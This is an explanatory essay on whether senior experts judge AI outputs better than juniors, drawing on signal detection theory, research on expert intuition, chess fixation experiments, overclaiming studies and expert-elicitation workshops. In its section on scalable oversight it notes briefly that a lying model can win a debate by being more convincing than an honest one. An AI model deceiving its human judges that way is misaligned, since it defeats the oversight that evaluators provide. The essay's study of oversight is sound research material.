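# Does seniority make human overseers better or worse judges of AI outputs?

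## What seniority is, and what it means to judge an AI output well

Human evaluation of AI means people checking what AI systems produce. An evaluator may decide whether a model's answer is correct, pick the better of two answers, or try to provoke a system into doing harm. Developers train models on these judgements and consult them before a release. Hospitals and universities use similar checks to catch mistakes before they reach patients or students.

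Who does the checking matters less for simple material. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement between annotators, reports that the pooled labels of non-experts can be highly reliable for tasks such as judging whether a sentence sounds positive. Models now also produce legal analysis and medical advice, which are harder to judge. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) describe domain experts moving from doing such tasks themselves to overseeing a machine that does them. A common instinct when deciding which experts to trust is to ask the most senior person available, or to give that person's vote extra weight. Whether this makes the checking more accurate has to be tested, and the answer depends a good deal on what "senior" and "accurate" mean.

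European law leaves open who is qualified to oversee an AI system. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires an organisation that deploys a high-risk system to assign oversight to competent and trained staff with sufficient authority. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, this duty has been postponed to 2 December 2027. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) cautions that adding a human to an automated decision does not by itself produce better outcomes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) list "who is qualified" among the questions the field still has to answer. In their own example, a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans.

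### The components of seniority

Seniority is a person's standing in a field, based on years of experience, rank or credentials, and reputation among colleagues. Evaluation programmes usually want domain knowledge, meaning what a person knows about the subject of the output. Because a CV doesn't show this knowledge, programmes use the years and titles it lists as a proxy.

Years of experience predict job performance much less well than tests of job knowledge do. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) brings together meta-analyses (statistical poolings of many studies) of such predictors. Job knowledge tests correlate with performance at 0.40, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, while years of experience correlate at 0.07. Squaring these figures shows that knowledge accounts for 16% of the differences in performance,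 and years for about half of one per cent. The correlation for years also varies between settings, and the low end of its reported range is slightly negative. Neither figure applies directly to evaluators, because job performance is much broader than catching a model's mistakes and the knowledge figure comes from people already in post. Still, the gap is wide enough that a programme able to test knowledge has little reason to count years instead.

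Reputation is also an imperfect measure of expertise. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) define expertise as domain-specific knowledge that leads to superior and reproducible performance. They distinguish it from social signs of expertise, such as credentials, seniority and confidence. They note that an astrologer can reason consistently and eloquently about the stars even when the predictions have no link to what happens. Stated confidence tracks accuracy only weakly, but confident people impress the colleagues who make reputations.

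A senior expert can be strong in some components of expertise and weaker in others. In *What is an expert?*, Caley, O'Leary and colleagues (2013) worked with taxonomists, the biologists who describe and name species, to break expertise in that profession into 18 basic factors, each scored from 0 to 10. They then applied the model to seven invented careers. The respected late-career specialist scores 10 for work with morphology (the form of the organism), 8 for prizes and 4 for the use of genetic data. The PhD student has no prizes but scores 5 for genetics, and the early-career researcher scores 7 for genetics. These scores show what Caley and colleagues considered plausible and are not measurements of real people. Still, the pattern is familiar, since a new PhD may be at ease with a method that spread after the department head had finished training. On these profiles, a laboratory that wanted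 someone to check an AI system's reading of DNA sequences should ask the early-career researcher, and one checking identifications from body form should ask the specialist. The model's overall rating puts the specialist well ahead because it averages over everything a taxonomist might do.

Research on AI evaluation adds to the confusion by using "expert" for any of the components. The expert annotators in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), a study of low-quality machine prose, each had 15 to 30 years of work as professional copy-editors and writers. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), which rated how far AI could automate various jobs, a current PhD student in the right speciality could qualify as an expert. Some of the domain experts whom Faas and colleagues recruited were bachelor students aged 20 to 22. *ReviewScore* (2025), on detecting misinformed peer reviews, more usefully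 reports each annotator's publication count separately from the relevance of the papers to that annotator. A finding that "experts did better" means little until the reader knows which components the study counted as expertise.

Rank has one use unrelated to accuracy, which is that it gives an overseer the power to intervene. That power is one of four things an effective overseer needs, according to a list Faas and colleagues take from Sterz and colleagues. The other three are enough knowledge to recognise a risk, self-control (which an exhausted or drunk person lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly. A senior post doesn't provide these.

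### What evaluators do

The simplest evaluation task is to label an output right or wrong. In a comparison task, the evaluator sees two outputs and chooses the better one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots, turns these choices into a reward for the model. An evaluator can choose the better of two bad answers, so someone with a good record at comparing outputs might not notice when both are wrong.

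Grading against a rubric means scoring an output on written criteria. A rubric can give a non-specialist some of a specialist's knowledge, but not all of it. For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), the researchers asked a colleague who had not worked with the communities to apply the communities' criteria. Without that background, the colleague thought one criterion forbade all embellishment of an artifact, which the rubric's designer had not meant.

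Finding the flaw in an argument takes more than deciding whether the argument is correct. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) points out that most oversight experiments score whether a judge correctly accepts or rejects a solution, and few check whether the judge found the real error. A judge who rejects a faulty proof because the notation looks odd therefore gets full credit. Labelling each step separately partly solves this problem. The paper describes one dataset that does this, PRM800K, which has 800,000 human labels on individual steps of model-written mathematics solutions.

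Red teaming means deliberately searching an AI system for harmful or faulty behaviour. Red teamers have to think of requests that produce such behaviour before they can judge it, so inventiveness matters as much as judgement.

All these tasks get harder as models improve, and research on scalable oversight tries to keep them possible. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to two definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making effective use of limited human oversight in training, and Bowman and colleagues (2022) as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. In debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person or weaker model judges. In critique, a model lists possible faults in an answer to help the evaluator. In a prover-verifier game, a strong model must produce solutions that a weaker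 checker can verify. Each method still depends on a judge, and *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that whether humans judge debates well enough is still an open empirical question, since a lying model can win by being more convincing. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), an experiment on ten scientific and technological discoveries, debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four oversight games in which success rates fell as the overseen system grew stronger. *Comprehension Audits* found no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

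Checking a task also differs from doing it, and people skilled at the task tend to slip back into doing it. Faas and colleagues ran co-design workshops with twelve people with grading experience, in four groups of three. Two groups were computer science students, and two were psychology doctoral students and a postdoc. An AI model had marked two test exercises with 41 student answers each, and the participants had 20 minutes to check its marks, or about 15 seconds an answer. In all four groups, most people began by regrading everything themselves and comparing their marks with the model's, but soon saw that they could not finish. One psychologist, who knew the task was oversight, explained, "I reverted to old habits of grading exams".

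On reflection, the groups preferred to check a subset. They proposed checking tests with zero or full marks and unusual answers, where they expected the AI to do worse, or students who had failed because of a harsh mark. Some wanted to do the answers that were easy or fun. The workshops collected approaches and feelings but did not measure accuracy, so we can't learn from them which plan catches the most errors. People at every academic level from bachelor student to postdoc regraded, which suggests that rank doesn't prevent it, though there were only twelve participants.

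One computer science student in the workshops focused on answers with full marks, considered this efficient, and felt bad about deducting points. Evaluators may notice a mistake but not be ready to act on it, so a fair comparison of junior and senior evaluators has to measure both whether they notice mistakes and whether they are ready to act on them.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the flagging threshold

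Suppose evaluators read AI outputs and flag those they think flawed. Sensitivity is the share of flawed outputs that a person flags. Specificity is the share of sound outputs that the person leaves alone. Now take a senior evaluator with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, and a junior with 0.85 and 0.80. Give each of them 2,000 outputs, of which 5% are flawed. (The figures are invented for the arithmetic.)

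| | Senior | Junior |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Specificity | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Flawed outputs caught, of 100 | 80 | 85 |
| Sound outputs wrongly flagged, of 1,900 | 190 | 380 |
| Share of flags that are right | 30% | 18% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.12 | 1.88 |

The junior catches more errors than the senior but also raises twice as many false alarms. There are 19 sound outputs for every flawed one, so the junior's false alarms far outnumber the extra errors caught. Most of the senior's flags are wrong too, which is normal when flaws are rare.

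The last row comes from signal detection theory, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose as a way to study overseers. The theory assumes that every output leaves the evaluator with some degree of suspicion. Sound outputs produce a bell curve of suspicion, and flawed outputs produce a second bell curve further up the scale. Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The flagging threshold is the level of suspicion at which the person speaks up. A lower threshold catches more flaws and raises more false alarms, while d′ stays where it was. (Langer and colleagues use "sensitivity" for d′ itself, whereas in medicine the word means the share of real cases caught.)

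To compute d′, one converts each rate into a position z on the standard bell curve and subtracts:

d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(1 − specificity)

For the senior, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12, and for the junior it is 1.04 − (−0.84) = 1.88. So the senior tells flawed from sound outputs better but flags less readily. If the senior flagged readily enough to raise as many false alarms as the junior, the same d′ would give a sensitivity of 0.90, which means catching 90 of the 100 flawed outputs against the junior's 85.

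Which of the two is better as they stand depends on costs. The junior's five extra catches come with 190 extra false alarms, or 38 for each. If a miss means a wrong drug dose and a false alarm means two minutes of rereading, 38 is a bargain. If each false alarm holds up a release for a day, it is not. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI, give the general rule for where the threshold should sit. A person should flag when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a flawed output as from a sound one, where

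β = (share sound ÷ share flawed) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of a catch + cost of a miss)

If 5% of outputs are flawed, sound outputs outnumber flawed ones 19 to 1. If missing a flaw is as bad as flagging a sound output, the evaluator should flag an output only when the evidence favours a flaw by at least 19 to 1. If missing a flaw is 19 times as bad, evidence that barely favours a flaw is enough.

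Accuracy alone doesn't show any of this. In the example, the senior judges 89.5% of the outputs correctly and the junior 80%, but a person who never flags anything scores 95%. Even two people with equal accuracy can make different kinds of errors. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that the design of an AI aid can shift how much evidence its users require while their overall performance looks the same, and that domain expertise did not prevent this. Such a shift matters for automation bias, which is accepting a machine's suggestion despite evidence that it is wrong, because a person may see the warning signs and still not flag the output.

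Peh and colleagues observe that counting only catches rewards suspicion, and they also score false alarms by placing true but surprising statements among the errors. On a short test, someone who finds all five errors has an observed rate of 1, for which z is infinite. The usual correction adds half a catch and one error to the count, which turns 5 out of 5 into 5.5 out of 6, or 0.92. With so few errors, one more miss changes d′ a lot, so a ranking of evaluators from a single short test is not very reliable.

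### What counts as the right answer

All of these figures require an answer key, a reference against which the judgement is scored. The best keys are facts, such as a positive biopsy result or a program crashing on a particular input.

Planted errors come close, because the experimenter puts a mistake into an output on purpose and so knows who caught it. When Peh and colleagues instructed a current model to state a falsehood about the test materials, it refused and sometimes revealed the trick in its explanation, so they now insert the errors by code after the model has replied. They copy kinds of error that earlier studies found common in machine-written summaries, such as claims that are not in the source. The test doesn't measure whether people catch kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

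The weakest answer key is the opinion of other experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) calls such labels "ground truth", which makes them sound firmer than they are. Using them does no harm for many purposes, but it invalidates a test of whether senior people judge better. *SIQA* (2026), a benchmark for the quality of scientific images, screened annotators on 30 images and kept those whose ratings correlated above 0.8 with a consensus score from senior annotators. That is a sensible way to get consistent ratings, but it can't reveal when a junior saw something the seniors missed.

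Scoring juniors against a senior panel's labels can mislead. Suppose the panel labels 100 outputs and gets 90 right, while a junior gets 95 right, including all ten that the panel got wrong. Scored against the panel, this junior gets only 85. A second junior who gives the same labels as the panel, mistakes included, scores 100, as does the panel itself. Juniors can at best tie with the panel under this method, so a finding that the seniors did better would be a result of the scoring.

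There is still a real argument for expert keys. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) holds that non-specialists cannot reliably judge whether health advice is clinically appropriate or an analysis of a geopolitical crisis is sound. There may be no fact to check the geopolitical analysis against, or none for years, so expert consensus may be the best reference available. The strength of that reference depends on how much the experts agree and why. The specialists in *Future of Work with AI Agents* reached agreement scores of 0.54 and 0.51 on their two ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Even high agreement does not prove that experts are right, because, as *Counting on Consensus* warns, experts with similar backgrounds can agree because of a shared bias.

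In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists, including 9 PhD students and 23 faculty members, judged human and AI reviews of 82 papers. For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged the same reviews. Even with this careful design, if a professor and a doctoral student disagreed, the data would show the disagreement but not which of them was right.

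## Theory: why experience should help, and why it should hurt

When a professor and a doctoral student disagree about an AI output, psychology gives reasons to trust either one. The professor has seen many more cases and may recognise a flaw at once. But long practice can make people settle for familiar answers, and feeling like an expert can make them overrate what they know. Most of the evidence comes from chess, quizzes and other tasks that don't involve AI, so applying it to people who judge AI outputs is an inference.

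### When experience produces skill

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuition was usually right. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that intuition is recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a memory that supplies the answer. A chess master can recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could spot infants with dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how.

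This kind of skill develops only when the environment contains valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what is true or about to happen, and when the person has long practice with quick, clear feedback. A fire commander has both, because a building about to collapse usually gives signs and the collapse soon follows. Long-range political forecasters have neither, and Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study, in which highly educated and experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers did.

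Similar reasoning explains why earlier researchers had reached opposite conclusions about experts. Shanteau (1992) pointed out in *Competence in experts* that decision researchers had mainly studied people such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied people such as physicists. His review found real expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and grain inspectors, but poor performance among stockbrokers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good with hard figures such as accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the normal case. Larrick and Feiler's later review describes a clear consensus that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

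### Do evaluators get a chance to learn?

Some AI outputs contain valid cues to whether they are correct. A drug dose ten times the usual maximum is suspicious whoever wrote it, and a pharmacist will see that at once. A forecast of which governments will fall in the next ten years contains hardly any such cues, so a senior diplomat checking it faces the same problem as Tetlock's experts.

Feedback is a bigger problem. Somebody usually rechecks the outputs an evaluator flags, but rarely the ones the evaluator passes. The invented senior evaluator from the earlier example catches 80 of 100 flawed outputs and wrongly flags 190 sound ones. If colleagues recheck only the flagged outputs, the senior learns of all 190 false alarms but none of the 20 misses. Years of learning from that feedback alone would raise an evaluator's threshold for flagging without improving their ability to tell flawed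 outputs from sound ones.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein use the psychologist Robin Hogarth's term "wicked environment" for settings where people learn the wrong lesson. Hogarth's best example is an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which spread the disease and made his hunches come true. A senior evaluator whose verdict becomes the official label has a milder form of the same problem, because any later check against the labels will confirm the verdict.

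The errors also change with each new model. An evaluator may have learned that wrong answers tend to be clumsily written, but the next model may make the same mistakes in fluent prose. Knowledge of the subject lasts longer than knowledge of how a particular model behaves. A surgeon with thirty years of practice has had feedback from thousands of patients, but a model released last month is as new to the surgeon as to a trainee. An older experiment with bridge players, by Frensch and Sternberg, suggests how such changes might affect experienced evaluators. Deep changes to the game disrupted the experts more than the novices, but the experts still played better.

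A programme could supply some of the missing feedback by planting errors in routine work and telling evaluators the same day which ones they missed. Without such feedback, years spent checking AI outputs should build much less skill than years spent in the underlying profession.

### Fixation on a familiar answer

The loss of flexibility that can come with long experience is usually called entrenchment. *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (Dane, 2010) defines it as high stability in a person's schemas, the mental frameworks that organise knowledge of a field. Dane proposes that entrenchment depends on the task environment and on where people direct their attention, as well as on expertise, so experts can avoid it. His proposal is theoretical, and the measurements of lost flexibility come from experiments on fixation.

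In the classic 1942 experiment, Abraham Luchins gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all solvable by the same long method. The next two puzzles also had a much shorter solution, and over 80% missed it. Luchins then set a puzzle that only the short method could solve, and 64% failed. In a comparison group that skipped the five practice puzzles, 5% failed.

Solving five puzzles doesn't make someone an expert, so Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, looked for the same effect in strong chess players. They showed each player a position with two ways to win: the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every young player learns, and a less familiar win in three moves. The players had unlimited time and were told to find the shortest win. Those who missed it then saw an almost identical position, in which moving one bishop had made the smothered mate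 impossible. All of them now found the three-move win, so they had been capable of finding it in the first position, but the familiar solution had kept them from seeing it.

A second experiment asked for the best move in five tactical problems, which the experts found easier than the mate problem. In both experiments, the researchers also gave weaker players the versions without the familiar solution, to see how far the fixation had lowered the experts' level of play. Every expert solved the easiest of the five problems, so the comparison uses the other four.

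| Experts, familiar solution present | Shortest mate | Four tactical problems | Weaker players, familiar solution removed | Shortest mate | Four tactical problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters* | 50% | 92% | Class A | 63% | 91% |
| Masters | 18% | 69% | Class B | 13% | 66% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | 35% | Class C | 0% | 47% |

*\*With Grandmasters in the tactical problems. In the mate problem, all the Grandmasters found the shortest win.*

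The weaker players in each row are about three standard deviations below the experts beside them, a gap at which they normally have no chance of winning a game. The presence of a good familiar move was enough to eliminate that gap.

The experts who missed the better move searched for about as long as those who found it. In the mate problem, every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed searched for a median of 8 or 9 seconds, and those who succeeded for 7 to 10. Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to twelve other strong players, who guessed that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter mate, but none did. A senior person who designs a checking process may similarly overestimate colleagues.

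The third experiment is closer to what an evaluator does. Twelve specialists in one line of play saw a position where a standard plan works, then one where a changed detail ruins it. In the last position the detail was still there, but other changes had made the plan good again. Four of the five Grandmasters found the plan, and none of the other seven players did. Most of those seven considered it and rejected it. An evaluator who has learned that a certain kind of answer is wrong could reject a sound answer in the same way, which would be a false alarm rather than a miss.

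Whenever chess players of different strength faced the same hard problem, the stronger ones did better, so the chess results don't support the idea that juniors make better checkers. In the mate problem, each additional 100 rating points multiplied the odds of finding the short win by 3.67. Fixation narrowed the experts' lead over weaker players but didn't reverse it, and Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the remedy for inflexibility is more expertise. A chess rating, however, is based on results against other rated players. Most professions have no comparable measure, and a job title or thirty years of service doesn't show how skilled an expert someone is.

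Experienced people have done worse than less experienced people on tasks related to the ones they know. Bilalić and colleagues review one study in which waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water surface in a tilted glass, and another in which people who knew a lot about baseball did worse on word puzzles designed so that baseball suggested the wrong answer. They reasonably object that serving drinks doesn't make anyone an expert in the judgement being tested. But checking an AI's answer is also related to the task an expert trained for, not the same, so a senior evaluator may sometimes have related experience without being an expert at checking.

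### Feeling like an expert

Fixation comes from what people know. Two other effects come from how much they think they know, which a senior title probably increases.

Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2015), in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds*, asked people to rate their knowledge of personal finance and of particular financial concepts, some of which were invented. People who thought they knew a lot about finance claimed more knowledge of the invented concepts, regardless of how much they actually knew. The effect was specific to the subject, so people who rated themselves highly in biology overclaimed in biology. Warning participants that some items were fictitious did not remove the pattern, which suggests that they weren't just trying to look good. To test whether feeling expert causes overclaiming, the last experiment gave some participants an easy geography quiz and others a difficult one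 (Bownds, 2015, *Overclaiming*, reporting the abstract). The easy quiz made people feel more expert, and they then claimed to know more places that don't exist.

This matters for AI outputs because models sometimes invent court cases and scientific papers. A lawyer who feels sure she has seen an invented precedent before won't look it up, but a trainee who has never heard of it may check and find nothing.

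The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, took the findings to mean that experts have trouble recognising when they are out of their depth. That goes further than the experiments, which measured people's sense of their own expertise and did not compare senior professionals with junior ones. Kahneman and Klein describe weather forecasters and engineers who typically refuse to judge matters outside their competence. These professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. On this view, overclaiming should be worst among senior professionals who rarely find out when they are wrong, as is often the case for people checking AI outputs.

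Expert status may also make people less open to other views. Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015), in *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, call this the earned-dogmatism effect. They hypothesize that social norms entitle experts to be fairly dogmatic, so people who feel like experts become more closed-minded. To test the norm, they had participants read about a man and judge his approach to politics. According to Business Insider's *There's a surprising danger to becoming an expert in your field*, participants were more likely to find his approach acceptable if the text presented him as an expert.

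The evidence that feeling expert changes a person's own thinking is weaker. Two of the researchers, posting on Reddit as OPEN-MINDED_EXPERTS in *Science AMA Series*, said that their measure responds to small, short-term manipulations and that they had not measured whether people sought out other information. In direct replications published in 2018, Calin-Jageman found the effect with only some of the methods for making people feel expert.

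In a separate line of evidence, *Dogmatism manifests in lowered information search under uncertainty* found that more dogmatic participants were less likely to seek further information after an initial decision, although their initial decisions were about as accurate as other people's. The effect appeared in two samples, but dogmatism accounted for only about 1% of the differences in searching. Even if seniority does make people more dogmatic, the resulting drop in searching seems too small to make their checking much more careless.

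### A model of catching an error

Experience can help at one stage of checking and hurt at another. To catch an error, an evaluator has to look closely at the flawed output, recognise the flaw and report it. The chance of catching it is therefore

P(caught) = P(looks closely) × P(recognises the flaw, having looked) × P(reports it, having recognised it)

This is the standard rule for the probability of a chain of events, and it holds as long as each probability counts only the cases that passed the previous stage. The result is the evaluator's sensitivity, split into three parts.

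Suppose a senior looks closely at half of the flawed outputs and recognises the flaw in 90% of those. A junior looks closely at 80% and recognises 60%. (These figures, like the reporting rates in the table, are invented.)

| | Senior | Junior |
|---|---|---|
| Looks closely | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Recognises the flaw, having looked | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Notices the flaw | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Reports it, having recognised it | 0.95 | 0.75 |
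| Catches the error | 0.43 | 0.36 |

Before reporting, the junior is slightly ahead. The senior leads in the last row only because juniors often keep quiet in front of seniors. The junior would do at least as well overall with a reporting rate at least 94% of the senior's (0.45 ÷ 0.48), which anonymous reports might make easy to reach.

The multiplication also suggests that the senior would be easier to improve than the junior. The senior would notice 72% of the flaws by looking closely at 80% of outputs. To reach the same 72%, the junior would have to learn to recognise 90% of the flaws in the outputs they look at closely. A smaller batch or an hour set aside for review might be enough for the senior, while the junior might need years of training. A programme that has already paid for senior evaluators should therefore make sure they have time to read the outputs.

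The model leaves out one advantage of seniority, since it assumes that nobody catches flaws at a glance. Kahneman and Klein call this kind of recognition skilled intuition, and some of the strongest chess players saw the best move immediately. Suppose that when they don't look closely, the senior still spots 20% of flaws and the junior 5%. The senior then notices 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55 of the flaws, and the junior 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.49. The gain from recognition should be largest in fields with regular cues and good feedback, and should shrink when a new AI model makes unfamiliar errors.

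Time spent is also a poor measure of how closely a reviewer has looked. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* describes an experiment in which experts consulted less information than novices but chose more diagnostic information and made more accurate judgements. A senior reviewer who reads only the two paragraphs likely to contain the error may have looked closely enough.

Overclaiming and closed-mindedness should mainly reduce close looking, because a person who feels certain sees no reason to check. Automation bias should also reduce it, because people become less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge. Fixation reduces recognition among people who did look, as it did in chess, while domain knowledge raises recognition. None of these studies supports a gap in looking as wide as 0.5 versus 0.8, so the theory gives only the direction of the effects, and their size has to come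 from the later evidence.

### What the theory predicts

Seniors should do better when everyone has to look closely and the flaw takes specialist knowledge to see, as in a short case with plenty of time, such as a single proof or diagnosis. Their advantage should be greatest if their profession gave them prompt feedback. *The moderating effects of problem characteristics* adds the hypothesis that experts' lead over novices is widest on moderately structured problems and narrowest on problems that are fully structured or have almost no structure. If seniors do no better even in these conditions, their years or rank probably did not bring domain knowledge.

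Juniors should do better when a flaw is easy to recognise but tedious to find, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist or a total that doesn't match its table on page 40. They should also do better relative to seniors when the output uses a method that spread after the seniors trained, or when a batch is long enough to tempt reviewers to skim. All of this depends on juniors reporting what they find. Their advantage in searching for flaws would grow if reviewers put in less effort as their careers go on, which peer review records can be used to check.

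Experience should make little difference when there are no valid cues, as in long-range political forecasting, or when a few minutes of instruction give everybody the knowledge they need. Boutin, Davis and colleagues (2022) came close to testing the second case in *Don't overthink it*. They gave 15 business analysts and 15 novices the same 75 diagrams of simple business processes, such as ordering fast food. A third had no error, a third had a planted error in the symbols or flow, and a third had a planted error in the meaning, such as steps in the wrong order. Everyone first went through a short presentation and three practice diagrams. The analysts were not significantly more accurate than the novices.

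The experts also tended to find more errors that weren't there. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and the paper's abstract contradicts it, reporting that the experts correctly identified more of the error-free diagrams. To count as an expert, an analyst needed only one project and 15 hours of work with such models, so the experiment is weak evidence about people with decades of experience. But it does show why the three-part model, which leaves out false alarms, isn't enough on its own.

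Most experiments record only whether an evaluator flagged the output, not why they missed an error. Eye-tracking or a log of opened sources can show whether the evaluator looked. To measure recognition, experimenters can point everyone to the flawed passage and ask what is wrong with it. To measure willingness to speak up, they can compare signed with anonymous reports. A senior evaluator who misses errors in routine work but finds them when pointed to the passage needs more time or a smaller batch, whereas one who still can't find them lacks the knowledge for the job.

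## Experts tested against known answers

The most direct way to test whether senior people judge better is to ask them questions whose answers are known or soon will be. Most of these tests asked experts to estimate quantities, make diagnoses or find mistakes in documents written by people, and did not involve AI.

Without a known answer, researchers can measure only how consistent people are. In *Uncertainty in experts' judgments exposes the vulnerability of research reporting anecdotes*, Sándor, Könnyű and Miklósi (2021) showed professional ornithologists, students of animal behaviour and lay people an 11-second video of a puffin holding a stick against its feathers, which some scientists had taken for tool use. The three groups interpreted it in much the same way, though the professionals answered similar questions somewhat more consistently. Nobody knows what the puffin was trying to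 do, so the study can't show whose interpretation was better.

### Status and accuracy in six workshops

In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested the belief that more experienced, better qualified and more highly regarded experts give better estimates. They ran six workshops in Australia and New Zealand in 2010, with 123 people who worked in fields such as medicine, quarantine and ecology. Every workshop included both relative novices and people with decades of experience.

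The participants first told one another about their training and careers. Each person then privately rated everyone in the room, including themselves, from 0 to 10 on how well they would do on test questions about the subject. Burgman and colleagues measured each person's status by the average rating the others gave them. This is a rather weak measure of reputation, because in some workshops most people had never met and had to base their ratings on a one-minute introduction.

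Participants next answered five to ten factual questions whose correct answers came from sources such as regulatory databases and unpublished experiments. For each question, they privately wrote down a best guess and a range. They then saw the whole group's answers, discussed them with a facilitator and privately answered again.

The questions concerned very different quantities, so the researchers put all the answers to a question on a common scale. The lowest value anyone gave became 0 and the highest became 1, with the truth counted among the values. The error on one question is then

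error = |log₁₀((truth + 1) ÷ (guess + 1))|

If the true value is 0.2 on this scale and the guess is 0.5, the error is log₁₀(1.5 ÷ 1.2), or about 0.10. Errors range from 0 for a perfect guess to about 0.30 for the worst possible one. A person's score is their average error over all the questions, so lower scores are better.

The participants agreed closely on who the experts were. Self-ratings and ratings by others correlated at 0.85 overall, and at 0.68 or more in every workshop. Status rose with years of experience in all six workshops, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. Its correlation with the number of publications varied more, from −0.12 to 0.59.

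The table shows how status correlated with error. A negative number means that people with higher status were more accurate.

| Workshop | People | Questions | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity and quarantine | 21 | 10 | −0.39 | 0.12 |
| Animal and plant biosecurity | 24 | 10 | 0.22 | −0.01 |
| Frog biology | 13 | 8 | 0.19 | −0.47 |
| Public health and medicine | 25 | 5 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
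| Risk analysis and biosecurity | 20 | 6 | −0.31 | −0.44 |
| Weed ecology | 14 | 8 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
| All six pooled | 117 | | −0.19 | −0.18 |

None of the twelve workshop correlations is statistically significant. Burgman and colleagues conclude that qualifications, track record and experience are often poor guides to performance, and that the only way to identify the accurate people is to test them. (The signs are easy to misread. The paper's own text describes the 0.19 for frog biology as a link between reputation and better performance, when it means the opposite.)

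### A small benefit that small groups can't detect

The workshops in this study were too small to show that status has nothing to do with accuracy. In a group of 20, a correlation has to reach 0.444 to be significant, and the risk analysis workshop came to 0.441 after discussion. If the true correlation were 0.19, a workshop of 20 would give a significant result only about one time in eight. Nine of the twelve correlations are also negative, the direction expected if people with higher status are more accurate.

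Pooling the workshops makes better use of the data. The pooled row in the table is a new calculation from the published correlations and not a result that Burgman and colleagues reported. It uses a standard method due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, which first converts each correlation r into

f = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

The next step is to average the six values of f, weighting each workshop by its number of people minus 3, and convert the average back into a correlation. This gives −0.19 before discussion (95% interval −0.37 to 0.01) and −0.18 afterwards (95% interval −0.36 to 0.01). Both intervals just include zero, so the data are compatible with no benefit, though they fit a small benefit better.

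Squaring the correlations shows that status would account for 3 to 4% of the differences in accuracy. If both status and accuracy follow bell curves, the higher-status person in a randomly chosen pair of participants would be the more accurate one about 56% of the time. That is better than chance, but not by enough to justify giving one person the final decision.

The true correlation may be somewhat stronger, because five to ten questions measure a person's accuracy only roughly, and luck in the scores weakens any correlation. If half of the variation in scores were luck, the true correlation would be 0.19 ÷ √0.5, or 0.27. Status would still explain only about 7% of the variation in people's real accuracy. The interval for the second round is probably too narrow, because people who have just discussed a question no longer answer independently.

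Burgman and colleagues also report that the group's average answer after discussion did about as well as the highest-status person's answer, or better. This comparison seems to favour the group, because it uses that person's answers from before the discussion. Discussion improved average accuracy in all six workshops, so the highest-status person would probably have improved too.

### Titles, fame and years of experience

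A later study used forecasts, so that nobody could look up the answers. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and the density of a coral-eating starfish. They could score predictions for 13 of the measurements, but not for the number of stranded turtles, because the authorities had changed the counting method in the meantime.

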